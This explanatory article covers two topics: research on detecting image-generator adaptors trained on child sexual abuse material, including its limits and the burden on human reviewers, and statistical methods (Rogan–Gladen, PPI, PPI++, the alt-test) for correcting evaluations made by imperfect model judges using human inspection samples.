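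They first tried the method on legal material, training 1,000 adaptors on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography. For comparison, they trained a second classifier directly on the adaptors' weights. On adaptors from datasets that neither classifier had seen, the weight-based classifier did better than Gaussian probing for two of the three generators tested. But for those two generators, it could also distinguish adaptors trained on two different collections of ordinary images, which Gaussian probing could do barely better than chance. The weight-based classifier had apparently learned to recognise datasets as well as sexual content.

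Relying on such shortcuts is risky because an uploader could disguise them. On about 1,000 adaptors from the website Civitai, Gaussian probing and the classifier based on weights each ranked a sexual adaptor above an ordinary one about 92% of the time. After the researchers rescaled the weights to remove differences in overall size, the figure fell to 83% for the classifier but rose slightly to 94% for Gaussian probing.

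For the main test, organisations with legal authority held adaptors specialised in CSAM, and the researchers never possessed them. The classifier had to distinguish the CSAM adaptors from ordinary and adult ones. The fourth column of the table gives the highest miss rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with the classifier catching every example.

| Generator | CSAM adaptors | Missed | Miss rate could be as high as | Ordinary adaptors wrongly flagged |
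|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 0 | 15% | Under 1% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 34 | 0 | 8% | Under 1% |
| Flux.1-dev | 74 | 0 | 4% | 4.2% |

The classifier also flagged about 2–4% of the adult adaptors. Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that some of these may have been trained on CSAM, in which case flagging them was correct.

A perfect detection rate is impressive, but the samples are small, and the limits in the table assume that the adaptors are independent of one another. If a few people made most of them, the test provides less evidence than it seems to. The CSAM adaptors may also have come from different sources than the Civitai ones, so the classifier could have learned to recognise something about their makers. The earlier tests make this less likely but didn't involve CSAM adaptors. The researchers have good reasons to withhold where these came from and how they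 were verified, but this prevents outsiders from checking. They say they aren't claiming near-perfect detection in practice.

False alarms would be a problem on a large website. Suppose users upload 100,000 adaptors, of which 100 specialise in CSAM, and the classifier catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 1,099 adaptors, and only 9% of those flags would be right. At the 4.2% false-alarm rate for Flux.1-dev, only about 2% would be right. The most direct way to check a flag, running the adaptor and looking at the result, is illegal. A website could hold flagged adaptors back while it checks their descriptions and sample images, or refer them to an organisation with the authority to investigate.

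Gaussian probing also tests only for adaptors trained directly on CSAM, not for every way a model could produce it. Two adaptors that are harmless separately might be harmful together, and a general-purpose generator might produce CSAM without any adaptor by combining concepts of children and sex from its training. The researchers haven't shown that the method works in either case.

### The people who still have to look

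Someone has to view harmful images to label examples, check a classifier or investigate a report. Suriyakumar and colleagues say this can be a substantial psychological burden, citing research that includes Steiger and colleagues' 2021 paper *The psychological well-being of content moderators*. That research is about commercial content moderators, whose workload may be very different from an AI evaluator's, but the images can be just as disturbing. AISI says the safeguards for authorised testing in the UK will include measures to protect researchers' wellbeing.

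The amount of AI-generated child sexual abuse material is growing. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds and assesses such material, identified 6,310 illegal AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025. These counts show how much material its analysts have to view, but they don't measure how viewing it affects them.

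Automatic sorting can greatly reduce the number of images people see, which is why Bouchaud and Semenzin used it, even though they were sorting requests rather than images. But it can also make each hour of review worse for the reviewer. Roughly half of a random sample of Grok's images would have been harmless, whereas almost all the images a classifier flags are harmful.

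## How can a few direct inspections correct a large text-based evaluation?

People can correct a judge's verdicts on thousands of images by inspecting a sample of only a few hundred and measuring how often the judge was wrong.

Suppose a text-based judge reads the prompts and captions of 10,000 generated images and flags 12% as faulty. People then inspect a random sample of 400. They find 72 faulty images, and the judge had flagged 36 of them. The judge had also flagged 12 images in the sample that people found no fault with.

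### Correcting for the judge's error rates

The Rogan–Gladen estimator was developed in 1978 to correct the results of medical screening tests. It uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity, both measured on the inspected sample. Sensitivity is the share of faulty images that the judge flags, here 36 ÷ 72 = 50%. Specificity is the share of fault-free images that it passes, here 316 ÷ 328 = 96.3%, so the false-alarm rate is 3.7%.

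If *θ* is the true share of faulty images, the judge's flags come partly from faulty images and partly from sound ones:

flag rate = sensitivity × *θ* + false-alarm rate × (1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives the estimator, in the form that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses:

*θ* = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

For the example, this is (0.120 − 0.037) ÷ (0.500 − 0.037) = 0.18, so about 18% of the images are faulty, not 12%.

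The same judge can also overcount faults. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overestimates low rates and underestimates high ones. If only 2% of the images were faulty, this judge would flag 0.50 × 2% + 0.037 × 98% = 4.6% of all images. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge will undercount faults in one collection because it did so in another.

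Researchers already use the correction for models that judge text. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether the two comments in each of 65,704 pairs, taken from reviews of scientific papers, were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The false-alarm rate is therefore estimated from only three mistakes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. This uncertainty would matter a great deal if similar pairs were rare. For example, if GPT-5.4 called 5% of pairs similar, the corrected share of similar pairs could be anywhere from zero to about 5%.

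### Adding the average gap

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), from 2023, doesn't use the judge's error rates. It takes the judge's average over all the images and adds the average gap between people and judge on the inspected sample. With 1 for "faulty" and 0 for "sound",

corrected rate = judge's average on all images + average of (person's verdict − judge's verdict) on the sample

In the example, the gap is +1 for the 36 faults the judge missed, −1 for its 12 false alarms and 0 for the other 352 images. The average gap is (36 − 12) ÷ 400 = 0.06, so the corrected rate is 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.18.

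The uncertainty comes mostly from the 400 gaps. Their variance is the average squared gap minus the square of the average gap, or 48 ÷ 400 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The judge's average over 10,000 images adds a little more:

standard error = √(0.1164 ÷ 400 + 0.12 × 0.88 ÷ 10,000) = 0.0174

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.4 percentage points. The inspections alone would give a standard error of √(0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 400) = 0.0192, and a 95% interval of plus or minus 3.8 points.

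A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight *λ*:

corrected rate = people's rate on the sample + *λ* × (judge's rate on all images − judge's rate on the sample)

With a weight of 0, the judge has no effect on the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. A weight of about 0.62 minimises the variance here and narrows the interval to plus or minus 3.2 points.

### How much a weak judge saves

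The table compares the methods. Its last column shows how many inspections would give the same precision without a judge.

| Method | Faulty images | 95% interval (points) | Equivalent inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12% | ±0.6 | – |
| 400 inspections alone | 18% | ±3.8 | 400 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 18% | ±5.9 | 160 |
| PPI | 18% | ±3.4 | 490 |
| PPI++ | 18% | ±3.2 | 560 |

The judge's 10,000 verdicts improve the estimate by at most as much as about 160 extra inspections would. The judge agrees with people on 88% of the sample, but calling every image sound would score 82%. Used alone, its verdicts give by far the narrowest interval, from 11.4% to 12.6%, but the right answer is well outside it.

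A better judge would reduce the number of inspections needed much further. If it caught 68 of the 72 faults and raised 4 false alarms, PPI would give plus or minus 1.6 points, as precise as about 2,300 inspections. But many judges are weak. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots' answers. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, a judge this accurate could replace at most about 13% of the human judgements, however many comparisons it graded. The researchers therefore train a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, and keep only the verdicts where it predicts agreement.

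Rogan–Gladen does worse here than ignoring the judge, because it uses the inspections only to measure the judge's error rates and discards the most direct evidence, that 72 of 400 random images were faulty. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI always has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen when the inspected images are a random sample of the collection.

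Rogan–Gladen has an advantage when the inspected sample comes from a different collection. Suppose people had inspected an older collection in which 40% of the images were faulty, and the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity there. The average gap would be about 18 points, and adding it to 12% would give 30%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 18%. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, but the advantage disappears if the judge's error rates also differ between the collections. Inspecting a random sample of the current images is safer.

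### Comparing two models

If a judge has the same error rates on two generators' pictures, its errors mostly cancel in a comparison. The false alarms common to both drop out, leaving

difference in flag rates = (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × true difference

With the judge in the example, a true difference of 10 points between two generators would appear as 4.6 points, but the better generator would still score higher.

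If the judge's error rates differ between generators, it can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose generator A is the one in the example, with 18% of its pictures faulty and 12% flagged. Generator B has 15% faulty, but its faults are more obvious and the judge catches 80% of them. The judge flags 15.1% of B's pictures, so B looks worse than A. If the evaluator then corrects B's result with the error rates measured on A, the estimate for B rises to 25%, which makes B look even worse compared with A's 18%.

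*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this with text. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Applying Rogan–Gladen with one set of error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ with a separate sample for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval of 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true figure. The judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, which no correction can make up for.

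Unequal errors also explain why the judge and the people ranked some versions of a model differently in the audit by Ahmed and colleagues. Their caption-based judge recorded mirages in 44.8% of the original model's replies to blank and wrong images, and in 51.4% of the replies from a version trained with the two stages of TIDE in reverse order. The people's rates, weighted to match the full set of replies, were 39.4% and 22.4%. The judge was therefore about 5 points too high for one model and 29 points too high for the other. Subtracting 5 points from both would have left the wrong one ahead. (Some of the gap may come from garbled replies, which only the judge counted as mirages.)

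People therefore need to inspect a sample from each generator, and the sample must be large when the generators perform similarly. With 400 inspections per generator and intervals like the one in the example, the difference between two generators has an interval of plus or minus 4.8 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus 3 points would take roughly 1,100 inspections per generator. Giving both generators the same prompts and inspecting both pictures for each sampled prompt usually narrows the interval, because some prompts are hard for every generator.

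### Choosing which images to inspect

A random sample is inefficient when the harm is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are harmful, and 80 of those are among 500 images flagged as suspicious by the judge's scores. A random sample of 400 would contain about four harmful images, giving an estimate of 1% with an interval of plus or minus 1 percentage point. If people instead inspect 200 of the suspicious images and 200 of the others, they will find about 32 harmful images, and the interval shrinks to plus or minus about 0.7 percentage points.

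The evaluator then has to undo the oversampling. Each suspicious image had a 200 in 500 chance of selection, so it stands for 2.5 images, while each of the others stands for 47.5. Without these weights, about 8% of the images would appear to be harmful. PPI can use the same weights. If *N* is the number of images and *πᵢ* is the chance that image *i* had of selection,

corrected rate = judge's average on all images + (1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (person's verdict − judge's verdict) ÷ *πᵢ*

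The sum runs over the inspected images. Every image needs some chance of selection, including those that look safe, because inspecting only flagged images reveals false alarms but not misses. People would probably find no harmful images among the 200 unsuspicious ones, but that result would be consistent with a rate of up to 1.5%, or about 140 harmful images that the judge missed.

It also helps to inspect more of the images where the judge is uncertain, such as those it gives a probability near 50%, or where two judges disagree. Ahmed and colleagues took seven replies from every combination of image type, model version and pair of verdicts from their two judges, which made disagreements more common in the sample than in the full set. Agreement between the main judge and people had a kappa of 0.59 before weighting and 0.63 after. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* (2026)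 oversamples a rare category, contradictions, in its audit of a judge that compared medical answers. Contradictions made up 40 of the 200 inspected pairs, and those 40 were 46% of all the contradictions in the full run.

Oversampling flagged images doesn't always help much. In the example with 72 faults, half of the faults are among the images the judge passed, so the evaluator still has to inspect mostly those images. The best split would be about 65 flagged images and 335 others, compared with 48 and 352 in the random sample. This would narrow the PPI++ interval by less than a tenth of a point.

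The evaluator should fix the selection rule before inspecting anything. If people find a fault and then look for more like it, an item's chance of being selected depends on earlier results, and the usual confidence intervals may be wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes versions of PPI for evaluators who want to choose items as they go.

### When the inspectors are wrong

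These corrections move the judge's rate towards what people reported, which may be wrong. If the inspectors in the example missed a fifth of the faults and raised no false alarms, the true rate would be 18% ÷ 0.8 = 22.5%. That is outside the PPI interval, which accounts only for sampling error.

Disagreement between annotators gives some idea of the problem. In the audit by Ahmed and colleagues, two annotators disagreed on 13 of 140 replies to blank images, 40 of 140 to wrong images from another field, and 46 of 140 to wrong images from the same field. A blank image is easy to recognise, but when one chest X-ray has been swapped for another, it is harder to decide whether the reply describes the one the model was shown. Disagreement was probably less common in the full set, because the sample favoured difficult cases.

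Human disagreement also gives a fairer standard for the judge. The judge's kappa of 0.63 with the final human labels looks poor by itself, but the two annotators reached only 0.71 with each other on the same weighting. (The comparison isn't exact, since a third person had settled the annotators' disagreements before the judge was compared with the labels.)

Some studies avoid the problem by dropping cases where annotators disagree. *Same Question, Different Source, Different Answer* reports a kappa of 0.842 between its judge and the human labels, but only on the 146 of 200 pairs where both annotators gave the same label. The other 54 were probably the hardest, so the judge may do considerably worse on the whole sample.

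A third person who reviews only the disagreements between two inspectors won't notice a fault that both missed. *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), a study of multimodal safety, had two annotators choose whether a system should allow, warn, review or refuse. They agreed on 85.51% of 27,819 labels. The researchers sent the 4,032 disagreements to a further review, along with 932 cases where the annotators agreed but a model's assessment differed. Reviewing those 932 cases may catch some errors that both annotators made, provided the model didn't make them too.

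### Can the judge replace a person?

An evaluator may want to stop using human inspectors for a task altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test for this decision, called the alt-test. It compares the judge with individual people, since even a careful person won't always match the majority. It works as follows:

1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the judge.
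2. The evaluator leaves out one person and checks, for each item, whether the judge or that person agrees better with the rest.
3. The evaluator calculates the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. The judge beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin *ε*, which allows for the lower cost of the judge.
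5. The evaluator repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Suppose the judge and one person tie on 80 of 100 images, the judge does better on 8 and the person does better on 12. The judge then does at least as well as the person on 88% of the images, and the person does at least as well as the judge on 92%. With a margin of 0.15, the judge's share has to be significantly above 77%, and it is (p ≈ 0.01). So a judge can "beat" a person while being slightly less accurate, which may be a sensible trade if the judge is cheap.

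The margin can also let a judge pass while missing rare harms. If 1% of images are harmful, a judge that calls every image safe will match people on nearly all of them and pass easily without finding any harmful images. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modified test for such unbalanced labels.

Omar and colleagues applied the alt-test to the 13 VLMs in their study of figurative phrases. Three annotators who knew the study's design labelled 100 of the sentences, and three who had only the guidelines labelled the other 100. Each VLM ran with four prompts, and none passed against the informed group with any of them. Against the guidelines-only group, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemma-3-27B passed at the prescribed margin of 0.15, and seven VLMs passed at 0.20.

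The group with only the guidelines agreed slightly less with one another (a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.65). A judge can more easily outperform a person who often disagrees with colleagues, so a careless panel can make the judge look like a good replacement. However, the difference in agreement wasn't statistically significant, and the groups labelled different sentences, so other explanations are possible. The judges also had to classify text while ignoring the picture, so their results are little evidence of whether they could replace people who inspect images. Adding an irrelevant image changed many of the judges' labels, so a pass applies only to the set-up that the evaluator tested.

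*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that doesn't require the same people to label every item. It repeatedly draws several human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to rise by up to a tenth, so if agreement among people is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, it may fall to 0.56. The measure corrects for chance, which makes it harder to pass by always giving the most common answer. Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, and in 95 when each judge used its best prompt. The second figure may overstate how well the judges do, since trying five prompts gives each of them more chances to pass.

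Both tests treat agreement among people as the standard. If three people and the judge all overlook a woman's third hand, the judge passes.

### What to report

Fiedler gives a checklist for evaluations that use model judges, including the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and a clear statement of whether the results are corrected. An evaluation that involves images should also state what the judge and the inspectors could see. Readers need at least the following:

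- What the judge received for each item, such as the prompt, a caption, metadata or the image itself, and who or what wrote any description.
- The result of the same test without images, both for a model that answers questions about them and for a judge that receives them.
- How many items people inspected from each model, how the evaluator selected them, and how often the inspectors disagreed.
- The raw rate, the corrected rate with its interval, and the method of correction.

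In the example, an evaluator could report that a judge given only prompts and captions flagged 12% of 10,000 images, and that people who inspected a random 400 found it had missed half of the faults. The evaluator could then give the PPI++ estimate of 18%, with a 95% interval from 14.8% to 21.2%. If the judge's error rates differ clearly between models, or if it does little better than chance on one of them, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction with the most favourable result.
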